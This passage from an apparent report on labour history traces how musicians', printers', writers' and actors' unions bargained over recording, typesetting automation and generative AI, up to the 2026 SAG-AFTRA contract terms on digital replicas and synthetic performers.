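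The union replies that a clause about unforeseen uses has to cover uses for which nobody has set a rate. Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) summarizes the union's account of a 1999 bargain, in which the companies could reuse recordings in ways not yet known but promised to pay musicians when they did. On the companies' reading, musicians would not be paid for uses that nobody had foreseen.

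The union has the better argument about the clause's purpose, but the companies have the better argument about its wording. The clause plainly says how to calculate the payment, and the calculation needs another agreement. A court could still decide that the companies owe something and work out a reasonable amount, but it would have to choose among very different rates. Suppose a company licensed 10,000 recordings for $50 million, and ten union musicians had played on each:

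| Rate borrowed from the 2017 contract | Total owed | Per player, per recording |
|---|---|---|
| A new three-hour session at the 2019 scale of $434.21 | $43.4 million | $434.21 |
| The $400 fee for sampling a recording | $4 million | $40 |
| 3 percent of revenue, as for some online uses | $1.5 million | $15, if divided equally |
| The companies' reading | Nothing | Nothing |

The first rate would take 87 percent of the license fee, and it is hard to believe the companies ever agreed to that. The others are more plausible, but the parties negotiated them for different uses.

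The union also has two fallback arguments. The first is that people may stream the music these models generate or use it in films, and existing contracts cover both uses. But the musicians would have to show that a new song used their recording, which is very difficult when a model has trained on millions of recordings. The second argument relies on the contract's sampling rules, which cover copying part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song. Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* reports the union's view that these rules set a rate for at least some of the conduct in dispute. The rules fit Udio's planned remixing service fairly well, but they fit training badly because the definition of a sample excludes copies of a whole recording, and a model does not normally play back its training recordings.

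The union's claim to information is stronger. Under Article 24 of the 2017 contract, a company must tell the union within 60 days of licensing a recording what the recording is, who has licensed it and what for. Warner told the court that it would be absurd to make companies report every licensing arrangement, but this text, to which its own letter refers the court, appears to require almost that. The union's complaint relies instead on Article 21, which ties the duty to give notice to the disputed new-use payment.

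### What the judge has decided

Judge Edgardo Ramos heard from both sides on July 21, 2026. He let the union amend its complaint and let the companies ask him to dismiss it. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*, he also paused discovery, so the companies do not yet have to hand over the licenses.

He asked Universal's lawyers, "why shouldn't you pay the authors of that music?" But he also compared the dispute to the one over sampling in rap, which unions and record companies had eventually settled by negotiation, and asked why AI was different. Universal's lawyer agreed that the companies should meet with the union and decide how musicians would benefit. The companies maintained that the existing contract did not entitle musicians to a payment.

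Warner's lawyer pointed out that the rates for video games and foreign licenses had come about in this way, after disputes over whether any existing AFM agreement applied. But the union argues that if the parties once disagreed about what the clause covered, its meaning is not clear enough for a judge to dismiss the case. To avoid dismissal, the union only needs to persuade him that its reading is plausible.

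Universal filed its motion to dismiss on August 5, and Warner Records and Atlantic followed on August 14. The union filed its opposition on September 4. Houghton (2026) reported in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that the judge was still considering the motions in mid-September. A ruling for the companies would leave the matter to bargaining. If the case continues, the union could obtain the licenses and learn how much the companies earned, which would help it in bargaining even if it lost at trial.

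### Who collects

Reuse pay goes to the people who did the work, which resolves the complaint that recording musicians made against the trust fund in the 1950s. Those who receive it therefore have a strong reason to defend it. When the rate is a percentage, the pay also rises with a recording's popularity, whereas a musician's check from the Special Payments Fund depends on how many sessions he has played.

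Reuse pay does very little for people who lose work to recordings. A pit violinist who lost her job in 1930 and never made a record would have received nothing from even the most generous residual. The trust fund could at least have paid her to play an occasional free concert. Reuse pay might have helped her only by making recorded music more expensive, and the payments have usually been too small to do that.

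The same people would be left out if the AFM won its case. A guitarist who played on hundreds of records in the 1980s could collect for each one that Universal or Warner licensed, even if he had since retired, but a guitarist starting out in 2026, who may lose years of session work to Suno and Udio, would have few old recordings to collect on. She might get some work from free concerts, which could receive part of the money under the contract's rules for small licenses.

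## Banning a machine or selling consent to it: synthesizers and newspaper typesetting

Unions that sought reuse pay accepted that employers would use a machine and asked only for part of the proceeds. Two other groups of workers had enough power, for a time, to influence how far employers could use one. For four decades the British Musicians' Union helped to limit how many hours of records the BBC could broadcast. New York's newspaper printers kept computers out of the composing room for about ten years, then accepted them in 1974 in exchange for lifetime jobs.

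### Needletime

The American appeals court that ruled against Paul Whiteman in 1940 left record companies with no control over what a radio station did with their records. In Britain, by contrast, a court had ruled in August 1933 that Carwardine's café in Bristol needed permission from the Gramophone Company, a subsidiary of EMI, to play the company's records in public. According to *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan 2016), EMI and Decca, which made nearly all British records, set up Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) in 1934 to sell licenses. The BBC, the country's only legal radio broadcaster until 1973, had to buy one.

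The license let the BBC play records for a fixed number of hours a week, called needletime, in return for an annual fee.

| Agreement | Hours of records allowed per week | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 14 on each station | £20,000 |
| 1941 | 21 on each station | £40,000 |
| 1947 | 30, falling to 22 in the third year | £65,000 |
| 1952 | 22, shared by three national networks | £70,000 |
| 1964 | 75 on the national networks | £335,500 |
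| 1968 | 82 on the national networks | £400,062 |
| 1978 | 127 on the national networks | £1.1 million |
| 1984 | 162 on the national networks | £5 million |

The later fees also paid for smaller allowances on television and on regional, local and overseas radio. Four networks broadcasting around the clock would fill 672 hours a week, so even the 1984 limit would have covered less than a quarter of them.

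The record companies originally wanted a limit because they thought people would not buy a record they could hear for nothing. The Musicians' Union wanted one because most of its members played live. The union never signed the agreements between PPL and the BBC, but both depended on its members, and the record companies worried that British musicians would stop recording, as the AFM's members had in 1942. In 1946 the union got PPL to promise a "progressive reduction" in the BBC's hours, and the BBC's next contract cut them by about a quarter over three years.

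The AFM stopped recording for 27 months and won no limit on the use of records on the air, whereas the British union won such a limit without a strike. The difference was mostly due to copyright, since American record companies could not have restricted radio stations even if the AFM had forced them to agree. The BBC was also unusually willing to accept a limit, because until at least the mid-1960s its officials generally agreed that music on the radio should be live as far as possible.

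### The work that the limit supported

Under the 1946 agreement PPL also gave the union 12.5 percent of its net income on behalf of session players. That was five times the share that American law now gives session musicians from satellite and internet radio. The British union spent the money on live music in general, including May Day concerts and loans to the London Symphony Orchestra and Ronnie Scott's jazz club, instead of passing it on to the players. PPL forbade the union to use the money for strikes against PPL's member companies.

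The union also accepted more airtime for records in exchange for work for musicians. In 1964 it stopped objecting to another 47 hours a week of records, and the BBC agreed to set up a training orchestra for about 65 young players, which ran from 1966 to 1977. When local stations received extra hours in 1978, the union got a guarantee of more live work. In 1981 the BBC guaranteed set amounts of spending on live musicians. When commercial radio began in 1973, each station could fill half its airtime with records, up to nine hours a day, but had to spend at least 3 percent of its advertising receipts on live music.

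The limit was especially useful to the union in 1980, when the BBC planned to close five of its eleven orchestras and its musicians struck. PPL told the BBC that it could not fill the gaps by playing records beyond its permitted hours. The BBC kept three of the five orchestras and gave enhanced payments to the players it dismissed.

The number of jobs needletime created is uncertain. John Morton, who led the union from 1971 to 1990, told Cloonan there was "absolutely no doubt" that allowing more records destroyed employment, but Cloonan points out that nobody had done much research on the question. Some of the work would surely have existed anyway, because the BBC believed in employing orchestras. But the pop station Radio 1, which opened in 1967, had far too few hours of needletime to fill its schedule with hit records, and presumably for that reason it hired dance orchestras to play cover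 versions of them.

This work meant that listeners heard music they liked less. The disc jockey Kenny Everett mocked the result as "Albert Scorn and the Strumalongs." The limit also led the BBC to invite bands to record special sessions, which even critics of the limit came to value.

### How needletime ended

By the 1960s musicians disagreed about the limit. Orchestral musicians still wanted it, but pop musicians wanted the radio to play their records. Unlicensed "pirate" stations, which broadcast from ships off the coast from 1964, showed how many people wanted to hear records all day. The union kept its position, and as late as 1970 a candidate to lead it opposed allowing the BBC to play any records at all.

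The record companies had mostly stopped believing that airplay hurt sales. They employed people to persuade the BBC to play the records whose use PPL was restricting. A BBC executive complained in 1974 that the corporation was paying about £5 each time it advertised a record for its maker. The companies kept the limit partly because they feared a recording strike, and by then the union's threat probably mattered more than any commercial reason for the limit.

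Commercial stations had no such loyalty to live music. Their association challenged PPL's charges before a tribunal in 1980. The wider dispute over collective licensing led to an inquiry by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the government's competition body. In 1988 the Commission found that needletime restricted competition and recommended abolishing it, and the government accepted the report. Broadcasters still had to pay for records, but PPL could no longer limit how many hours they played. The Commission also ended the clauses in PPL's licenses that made large dance venues hire live musicians.

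The record companies therefore kept their income, while the musicians lost the part of the system that had protected live work. Denis Scard, a later leader of the union, said its influence "went right down the pan." The union was legally weak because the right to restrict records belonged to the companies. It could only press them to use that right, and when the government took it away, the union had no similar right of its own.

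### The synthesizer motion of 1982

Only one branch of the same union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, and it never became national policy. MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* repeats the popular story that the union itself banned them in 1982, and adds that it lifted the ban in 1997.

The singer Barry Manilow had toured Britain that January with synthesizers in place of the orchestra he had used on his previous tour. On May 23 the union's Central London Branch passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and other devices that could imitate conventional instruments. The branch was particularly worried about the pit orchestras of the West End, London's theater district. The union's national executive instead passed a much more nuanced resolution in November, according to *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022).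 Cloonan also says a ban was never official policy.

Duxson nevertheless ends by saying that the union lifted its ban in the late 1990s, although there was no national ban to lift. The mistake may have started with the union's decision to admit disc jockeys, which MusicRadar dates to 1997. MusicRadar found no case of anyone being stopped from playing a synthesizer. The motion mainly led to ridicule in the music press, which called the branch "MU loonies," and to a short-lived Union of Sound Synthesists, formed by players who objected to the motion.

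The union could hardly have enforced a ban. PPL controlled the use of records on the radio, but nobody had comparable control over synthesizers, which any musician could buy. Many of the people playing them were also union members. Morton told the magazine One Two Testing in *Gig Tactics* (1985) that the union's session players included synthesizer players and operators of the Linn drum machine.

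Morton said complaints about synthesizers came from people who had lost work and did not amount to a policy. He cared about the number of players on commercial jobs: "that job's worth 10 people, 10 people ought to be working on it." A band could use synthesizers as it liked on its own records, but an arranger who hired two violinists and a synthesizer to avoid paying for a full string section could expect the union to object. The union had apparently never written this distinction down, and it would have been hard to apply because the two kinds of recording might sound the same.

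In practice the union bargained over particular shows. It let the skaters Torvill and Dean tour with recorded music because they had a new tape made, which gave musicians some work. Another skater, Robin Cousins, wanted to use a tape copied from commercial records. The union told him to hire an orchestra, he refused, and the show did not go ahead, so no one got any work from it. Morton said later that the union would probably have settled for a new tape and a band in the interval.

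The union did embargo the recording of library music in Britain from 1965 to 1978, according to *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023). Library music consists of stock recordings that film and television producers can use instead of hiring players for a new score. The union could enforce this embargo because making the recordings required musicians. A synthesizer needed only one player, who had good reason to accept the job.

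### Bogus type and the strike of 1962

New York's newspaper printers had far more control over their machines. Typographical Union No. 6, known as Big Six, represented the workers who set type for the city's papers. They worked mostly on Linotypes, keyboard machines that cast lines of type in hot metal. Their most notorious work rule had them set "bogus" type, duplicate advertisements that they then threw away. The Supreme Court had upheld the practice in 1953.

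Bogus became widespread around 1900, when advertisers began sending newspapers ready-made molds. Time's *The Bogus Battle* describes how printers even proofread and corrected the duplicate type they set. A mold let many newspapers use one printer's work, much as a record let many stations use one performance.

Setting bogus took up little of the printers' time, so the rule protected few jobs. It also could not protect printers against computerized typesetting, which threatened all their typesetting work, including the news. To protect that work, they needed control over whether newspapers brought in the machines.

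They gained much of that control through a strike that shut the city's papers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963. The Times hoped to start computerized typesetting in 1964. But *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) recounts that the publishers gave up their right to new forms of automation in the bargaining that followed the strike. They had just learned how much money a long stoppage cost them, since a newspaper cannot sell a missed edition or its advertisements later.

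The union was already willing to sell its consent, but at a high price. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the local's leader, Bertram Powers, asked for half the wages it would save. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, said the paper's finances were too weak to afford this, and she got rid of the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. The printers kept their work, but the Post lost a saving that might have made it more secure.

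The American Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and other staff, was almost as alarmed as the publishers by the printers' resistance to computers. The long strike had hastened the closing of the New York Mirror, as Time's *Settlement in New York* noted, and the closing eliminated jobs far beyond the composing room.

### The contract of 1974

By 1974 the printers' position had weakened, but they still won job guarantees in exchange for letting the New York Times and Daily News automate their typesetting. Under an eleven-year agreement reached on July 29, the newspapers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reports that union members approved the agreement by 1,009 votes to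 41, using white and black marbles as ballots.

Powers had gone to a trade show the previous September, disguised as an apprentice, to look at a new photocomposing machine, which set type photographically instead of in metal. A salesman told him it could make union printers unnecessary. When Big Six struck the Daily News in May 1974, the paper showed that it could print two million copies a day without union printers. Powers still won the guarantees, which the account that History of Information quotes compares to pulling a rabbit out of a hat.

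The publishers had practical reasons to pay for the printers' consent. Management could get a paper out during a strike, but that did not mean it could do so for years, with hostile printers outside and other unions deciding whether to help the printers. The Times may also have been less ready than the News. And the publishers stood to save money every year after the printers retired, so they could afford to pay a lot for a peaceful change.

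The main cost of a lifetime guarantee is the pay of workers the employer no longer needs. Suppose a computer replaces 100 printers who each earn $300 a week. If the paper could dismiss them all at once, it would save $30,000 a week. Under the terms Powers had asked of the Post, it would owe the union half of that, $15,000 a week, for as long as the arrangement lasted. Under lifetime guarantees, it would save nothing at first. But if ten printers left each year and the paper replaced none, the weekly cost of their wages would fall to $15,000 after five years and to nothing after ten.

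Over those ten years the two arrangements would cost about the same. After that the guarantee would cost nothing, while the half share could continue forever. If only five printers left each year, the guarantee would last twenty years. A guarantee therefore costs least when the workers are near retirement, as many Linotype operators in New York must have been after decades at the keyboard. The example overstates the guarantee's cost, because the papers could give some of the printers useful work in the new system.

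The conversion took time even after the printers agreed. The Times published its last Linotype edition on July 2, 1978, and switched to photocomposition the next day, fourteen years after it had first hoped to start computerizing. A printer who was 50 in 1964 would have been 64 by then, so for many members the delay was worth nearly as much as the guarantee.

The deal also depended on timing. Pit musicians had tried to sell their consent to sound film after theaters had installed it, and usually got a few jobs for a year. The printers would have gotten little more if they had waited until every paper could publish without them. They might have been able to ask for more in 1964, when they could still shut down the whole city, but publishers knew less then about how much the machines would save, and the Post's reaction suggests that some would have refused.

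### Why most musicians could not make the same deal

The printers worked for a few large employers that expected to remain in business for decades. Both sides could also count the people whose jobs were at stake, who numbered 810 at the Times. Musicians rarely had either advantage. *Musicians as Workers* (Cloonan, 2014) reports that in recent years fewer than 10 percent of the Musicians' Union's members were likely to have a permanent contract with one employer, and it describes many of the rest as small businesses.

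The jobs of the players who accompanied Manilow on his earlier tour ended with that tour, so he did not dismiss them when he brought synthesizers in 1982. The union could reasonably believe that an orchestra had lost work, but it couldn't say which violinists he owed or for how long. The next year's work might have gone to different players. A lifetime guarantee from a touring singer would also have been worth little, since he might never tour Britain again.

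Printers also had bargaining power because their employers had to finish a newspaper every night, while a recording session can usually wait a month or move to another country. An orchestra at a sold-out show has some of the same power, but only until the show closes.

The exceptions fit this explanation well. The BBC's orchestras had permanent jobs, and in 1980 they struck and won either continued employment or enhanced redundancy pay. The union could trade needletime for jobs because the BBC would still be there to keep its promises. Broadway's players have no permanent employer, but the same theaters need orchestras year after year, and the union kept minimum orchestra sizes there when virtual orchestras appeared.

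Broadway's minimums protect positions, while the printers' guarantees protected particular people. A minimum of 18 players keeps 18 chairs in the pit, so a young musician can fill one when an older player retires. A printer's job could disappear when its holder left.

### Future printers and the union they did not join

The agreement was good for nearly everyone who voted on it. The guarantees covered 1,785 people and only 1,050 voted, so most voters were presumably protecting their own jobs. The agreement gave nothing to people who might have become printers in 1980, and they had no vote on it.

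Young people who could no longer enter the trade did lose something, but less than it may seem. Most of those jobs would have disappeared anyway once the newspapers automated, and someone who had not yet learned to operate a Linotype could choose another trade far more easily than a 50-year-old printer who had done little else. If a union can protect only one of them, the older printer has the stronger claim. The printers' union had little reason to raise the separate question of whether newspapers should have used some of the savings to help young people enter other work.

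Under the contract, the union would slowly close. Time expected it to shrink the local radically. Each retirement would leave fewer members to pay dues and fewer who could hurt a publisher by striking. The remaining printers had to rely increasingly on being able to enforce the contract and on their newspaper's survival, since a lifetime guarantee from a paper that closed, as the Mirror had, would be worthless.

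Detroit's newspapers eventually began buying back the same kind of guarantee. After a strike that ended in 1997, a new ten-year contract offered early retirement to about 90 workers who still had lifetime job guarantees. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), which the printers had by then joined, reported that each could take $70,000, paid over three, five or ten years. If all 90 had accepted, the payments would have totaled about $6.3 million. The offer was voluntary because the guarantees meant the papers had to buy each printer out.

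The Musicians' Union protected its members' jobs much less securely, but it kept recruiting. It had about 38,000 members in 1985 and 30,446 in 2013, after total British union membership had fallen by half. Cloonan found that by then many musicians were joining for services such as cheap instrument insurance and help with promoters who would not pay.

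## Union terms for generative AI, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 no union could keep generative AI out of its industry the way New York's printers had kept computers out of the composing room. Anyone could use the tools, and film studios and record companies already owned much of the material that AI developers wanted for training. But the studios still needed writers and actors for nearly everything they made, and both groups could strike. Over the next three years their unions won rules on consent, pay for digital copies of performers and a few minimums. Actors and singers also won charges on AI-generated performances in advertisements and recordings, but not in film and television.

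### The strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America struck on May 2, 2023. SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, singers, broadcasters and other performers, followed in July. Writers and screen actors had not been on strike together since 1960. AI was central to the actors' talks, according to Reuters' *SAG-AFTRA union secures AI protections for artists in deal with major* (2024). The writers settled in late September, and SAG-AFTRA suspended its strike order on November 9.

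The writers mainly protected their pay and credit. Under their 2023 contract, a studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft, but it must disclose that AI produced it and must pay and credit the writer as if the draft did not exist. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft for a few dollars and pay a writer $40,000 to rewrite it. The rule requires the studio to pay the $100,000 minimum even when it supplies an AI draft.

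The writers also won a hiring quota. A television series with a writers' room must employ at least three writers for a short season and six for a season of 13 episodes or more. A series that one person writes is exempt. Like Broadway's minimums, the quota protects a set number of jobs regardless of what machines can do.

The writers got almost nothing on AI training. The 2023 contract does not stop studios from training AI on scripts or require them to pay for it. The Guild kept only its right to argue that such training is already illegal or breaks the contract. This was a weak position because studios usually own the scripts they commission.

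Actors won stronger terms for digital replicas of themselves than for synthetic performers, which are not copies of real people. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*, lists informed consent and fair pay for replicas among the gains of the 2023 strike. A studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer had to notify the union and bargain, but the contract set no price and no test for when the studio could go ahead.

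### A stockpile that can learn new lines

Record companies held out during the 1948 recording ban by stockpiling music, but they could not stockpile songs nobody had written yet. Digital replicas remove that limit, because an employer with enough of them could keep producing new work throughout a strike. The Commercials Contract between SAG-AFTRA (2025) and advertisers defines a replica as a program that can generate "new performances not previously rendered" by the actor.

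The unions bargained for the right to withdraw actors' digital replicas, as well as the actors themselves, during a strike. The AFM had no comparable right in 1948. Under the Commercials Contract, an actor's consent to new replica performances is suspended while the union is on strike against that contract. The 2026 film and television contract has a similar rule, but it applies only where the studio needs the actor's consent. Both rules cover only replicas, so they would not by themselves stop an employer from using synthetic performers during a strike.

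Video game performers won a similar clause by striking. They stopped work for the large game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI, and SAG-AFTRA signed other developers one at a time, as the AFM had done with record companies in 1943. By the spring of 2025, the union had signed over 195 games to interim and low-budget agreements. These were mostly independent titles, and they probably put much less pressure on the big publishers than Decca had put on RCA Victor, because small developers don't take away the audience for a famous series. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and in July members ratified a contract that required consent and disclosure for replicas and let performers suspend their consent during a strike.

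The Commercials Contract requires a "reasonably specific description" of what a replica will do, so that the actor knows what she is consenting to. In the contract's example, an actor agrees that her replica may float through her house to show how light a yogurt is. The advertiser may later show the replica riding a magic carpet, because that also conveys lightness. The advertiser must ask her again before showing the replica meditating on a mountain or changing its hair color or accent.

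An individual actor's right to refuse is still weaker than a union's. If an advertiser first asks for consent on the day of the shoot and the actor says no, it must pay her for the day but may dismiss her. An actor who needs the job will usually agree. The refusal Petrillo led in 1942 was effective because no union member could take work that another had turned down.

The 2026 film contract also closed gaps in the 2023 rules. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) reproduces its AI terms. In 2023 the union had left actors who owned replicas of themselves to set their own price for renting them to studios. From July 2026 these actors must receive at least the minimum daily rate for an actor, and residuals if a live actor would have earned them in the role. Studios must also ask before using a replica to dub a performance into another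 language, but only for films that start shooting from July 2027.

Some of the new terms are weaker than they appear. A studio now needs an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, but it does not automatically have to tell the actor the reason.

### The Tilly tax

SAG-AFTRA's most ambitious proposal for 2026 was nicknamed after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicized AI actress. It would have required a producer who used a synthetic performer to pay a union fund what a union member would have earned for the role. Swezey reported that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told a labor conference in March, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans."

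The tax resembled the standby pay that the AFM had once collected from radio stations. If an actor costs $20,000 and a synthetic performer costs $1,000, a tax of $20,000 would make the synthetic performer $1,000 more expensive. But a human actor also needs travel, makeup, meals and time on a set. If those cost another $3,000, the synthetic performer would still be $2,000 cheaper.

Studios would not seriously discuss the payment. Two studio sources told TheWrap, for its article *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long been reluctant to accept contract terms for a technology before anyone has established how to use it, and this reluctance contributed to the 2023 deadlock over AI.

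This reason was not very convincing. A studio with no plans to use synthetic performers would never have paid the tax, so it could have agreed to it and asked for something in return. The studios presumably wanted to keep the option of using them, and may also have feared setting a precedent, as RCA Victor and Columbia had in the 1940s. Still, they had some reason to be cautious, because the tax would have taken away all the savings in wages for the length of the contract, before anyone knew how large those savings would be or which roles synthetic performers could play.

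The actors began talks with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios, on February 9, 2026. The two sides paused in mid-March so the studios could bargain with the writers. According to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), they resumed on April 27 and reached a deal on May 2.

Instead of the tax, the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If the producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and ask for damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

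Members ratified the contract on June 4. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* (Fuster, 2026) reported 91.42 percent in favor on a turnout of 19.25 percent, so fewer than 18 percent of eligible members voted for it. This result is weak evidence of enthusiasm, but the low turnout also suggests few members were angry enough to organize against the deal.

### How well an undefined standard can bind

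Insiders told TheWrap that the contract does not define "significant additional value," but the phrase can still be useful. The Supreme Court upheld a similarly vague standard in the Lea Act, and Petrillo escaped conviction because the government had the burden of proof. Under the actors' contract, the producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds value, so the producer should lose if the evidence is unclear.

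The test is harder to pass because a producer must show that the synthetic performer adds significant value compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If the producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can answer that a replica cannot be hurt either. Crabtree-Ireland sees very little difference in what the two can do. The main difference is that the actor behind a replica can refuse its use and expects to be paid.

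If he is right, a synthetic performer's chief advantages over a replica are lower cost and not having to negotiate with an actor. The union can argue that these benefit the producer, not the picture, but a producer could reply that $500,000 saved on the cast paid for a better battle scene. The contract does not clearly settle this, and an arbitrator who accepted the producer's argument would greatly weaken the test.

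Another weakness is that the studios stated what they "do not intend" to do, so a producer could say its plans had changed. The union would answer that the contract lets it seek damages when a producer violates these commitments, and that this right would be pointless if any change of mind were an excuse. The union probably has the better argument, but it might have to win in arbitration before other producers took the commitment seriously.

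Damages matter more than the exact wording. The producer in the earlier example saves $19,000 by replacing a $20,000 actor. If the union would win half of such cases and the arbitrator would award $20,000 in each, the producer should expect to pay $10,000 and would still gain $9,000, apart from legal costs. Damages would have to reach $38,000 to remove that gain, or $76,000 if the union would win only a quarter of the cases. The tax would have removed the gain every time without a hearing. The new system can deter producers as effectively as the tax would have only if arbitrators are willing to award several times an actor's pay, which the contract allows but does not require.

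Delay is a more reliable deterrent, at least for small roles. Crabtree-Ireland expects notice, bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. A producer will not want to delay a shoot to save one day's pay on a waiter with two lines. But a producer who plans a synthetic lead a year ahead can easily allow a month for this process, and the saving is much larger. The rule may therefore protect minor actors best, which would be good for the union because many of its members depend on small parts.

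Crabtree-Ireland also argues that uncertainty will deter studios, because they cannot know what an arbitrator will decide. This is probably true at first, but after a few decisions studios will know much better which uses are safe. A strict early ruling would make the standard stronger than its wording, but if the ruling were lenient, every studio could copy the use it allowed.

If that happens, the union may have to wait a long time to fix the wording, because the contract runs until June 30, 2030, a year longer than usual. The studios proposed the extra year for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), and the union agreed once they had made it worthwhile. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the writers had also ratified a four-year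 deal.

The studios' concessions included higher contributions to pensions and health care. Minimum pay will rise more slowly than under the 2023 contract, by 3 percent a year, or 12.6 percent over four years, compared with 15.2 percent over three. The studios have four years to experiment with AI under rules that the union won and can test, but cannot easily rewrite during that time.

Actors won little more on AI training than writers had in 2023. If a studio licenses filmed performances to train AI, it must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any." These duties apply only when an unaffiliated company pays for the license and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trains its own private model does not have to notify the union under this clause.

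### What advertisers pay

Advertisers agreed to something close to the Tilly tax a year before the studios refused it. The three-year Commercials Contract, which took effect in April 2025, requires payment for both replicas and synthetic performers, but the payments for each go to different people.

When an advertiser uses an actor's replica in a new commercial, it pays her one and a half session fees, plus the same use fees she would have earned by appearing in person. The advertiser may count one session fee toward the use fees. If the session fee is $800, the advertiser pays $1,200 for the session and can deduct $800 of that from what it owes for showing the commercial. The other $400 is extra, so the actor earns a little more than she would have by appearing in person.

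No actor can collect payment for a synthetic performer, so the money goes to the union's health and retirement plans. If the commercial also has at least one human actor on camera, the advertiser owes the plans one and a half session fees, with the usual benefit contributions, and the use and holding fees a human would have earned. Holding fees keep a commercial available for use. The plans then tell the union which role the synthetic performer played.

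Suppose a commercial with five on-camera roles runs for a year on streaming services, for which the minimum use fee is $10,000 per actor. The table assumes an $800 session fee and leaves out holding fees, credits and benefit contributions.

| Cast | Paid to actors | Paid to the plans for synthetic performers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | $54,000 | Nothing | $54,000 |
| One human, four synthetic performers | $10,800 | $44,800 | $55,600 |
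| Five synthetic performers | Nothing | Open to negotiation | Unknown |

The charge works well as long as at least one human actor remains. Replacing four of the five actors would cost $1,600 more in fees, so an advertiser would do it only if it saved at least that much on filming or wanted something human actors could not provide. The charge works less well for actors who earn more than the minimum, because it is based on minimum rates. An advertiser that replaced a $50,000 actor with a synthetic performer would owe the plans $11,200 and save the rest.

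The largest gap is in the bottom row. When a commercial has no human actors, the advertiser and the union must negotiate over the contribution, "if any." An advertiser that has already replaced four actors therefore has a strong reason to replace the fifth, because its bill could fall from $55,600 to nothing. SAG-AFTRA (2025) left out "if any" in its summary for members. The union exaggerated when it claimed that the contract would "remove economic advantages" of synthetic performers in the commercials that threaten its members most.

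The contract may fill the gap with another rule, which bars advertisers from using synthetic performers "primarily or materially for reasons of economy." An advertiser that breaks this rule must pay the plans what a human would have received in the role. The union could argue that an all-synthetic cast is nearly always a way to save money, but it would have to show why the advertiser chose it, and an advertiser can usually find an artistic reason. Where a human actor is also on camera, the rule adds little, because the penalty is about the same as the ordinary charge.

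The definition of a synthetic performer also excludes characters with a human voice. An advertiser could apparently generate five faces and bodies, hire voice actors to speak for them and owe no synthetic charge. It would pay each voice actor $7,500 for a year of streaming, compared with $10,000 for an actor on camera. The exception preserves some work, but for voice actors rather than on-camera actors. The film contract's definition has the same exception.

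Advertisers also accepted a stricter rule on training than the studios did. They may not use performances under the contract to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. Because this right is collective, a company cannot avoid the rule by getting consent from individual actors.

The contract also keeps an old quota, under which its terms cover 45 extras in a crowd scene. Replicas do not count toward that number, so advertisers cannot use them to fill the quota. Broadway's musicians had needed a strike to close a similar loophole, but the union closed this one before advertisers had much chance to use it.

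### Songs without a singer

Record companies accepted a charge on synthetic voices even earlier. SAG-AFTRA, which represents singers, and the AFM, which represents instrumentalists, bargain separately with the major labels. Singers approved the 2024 Sound Recordings Code on April 30, 2024, by 97.69 percent to 2.31 percent, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Members Ratify Sound Recordings Contract*.

The Code already required labels to pay part of their streaming income into the Sound Recordings Distribution Fund, which shares it among singers. If a label releases a song with a purely synthetic voice, it must pay the fund "as though a human performer had voiced the track," according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025). If the label licenses the song for another use, such as in a film, it must notify the union and negotiate a payment.

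This payment is much smaller than the Tilly tax would have been. Suppose a song earns $1 million from streaming and the label owes the fund $5,000 of it, whether or not a human sings. Replacing a session singer who would have cost $1,000 saves the label $1,000, and replacing a star entitled to 15 percent of the income saves it $150,000. The charge stops a label from avoiding its payments to the fund by using a synthetic singer, but it does not make a synthetic singer cost as much as a human one.

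The payment is also easier to collect than a charge that depends on motive, because a label does not have to explain why it used a synthetic voice and an arbitrator does not have to judge whether the voice improved the song. The payment rises with the song's popularity, whereas an advertiser pays the same fees for a commercial whether people love or ignore it.

Both charges apply only when a union employer makes the synthetic performance. If someone with no union contract generates a song on Suno and puts it on a streaming service, no label releases it, so the fund receives nothing. The song may still take listeners from human singers. Television producers had to go abroad to escape the levy of the 1950s, but an outsider can avoid these charges by using an AI music generator at home.

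The union will soon have to defend the arrangement in bargaining, because the Code expires on December 31, 2026.

A session singer has more protection against being copied. A label needs her separate written consent to release a song with a replica of her voice, generally for each project. It must also pay her for at least three "sides," the union's unit for a recorded song, so using her replica on one song costs the label three times the basic fee.

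### Refusing the scanner

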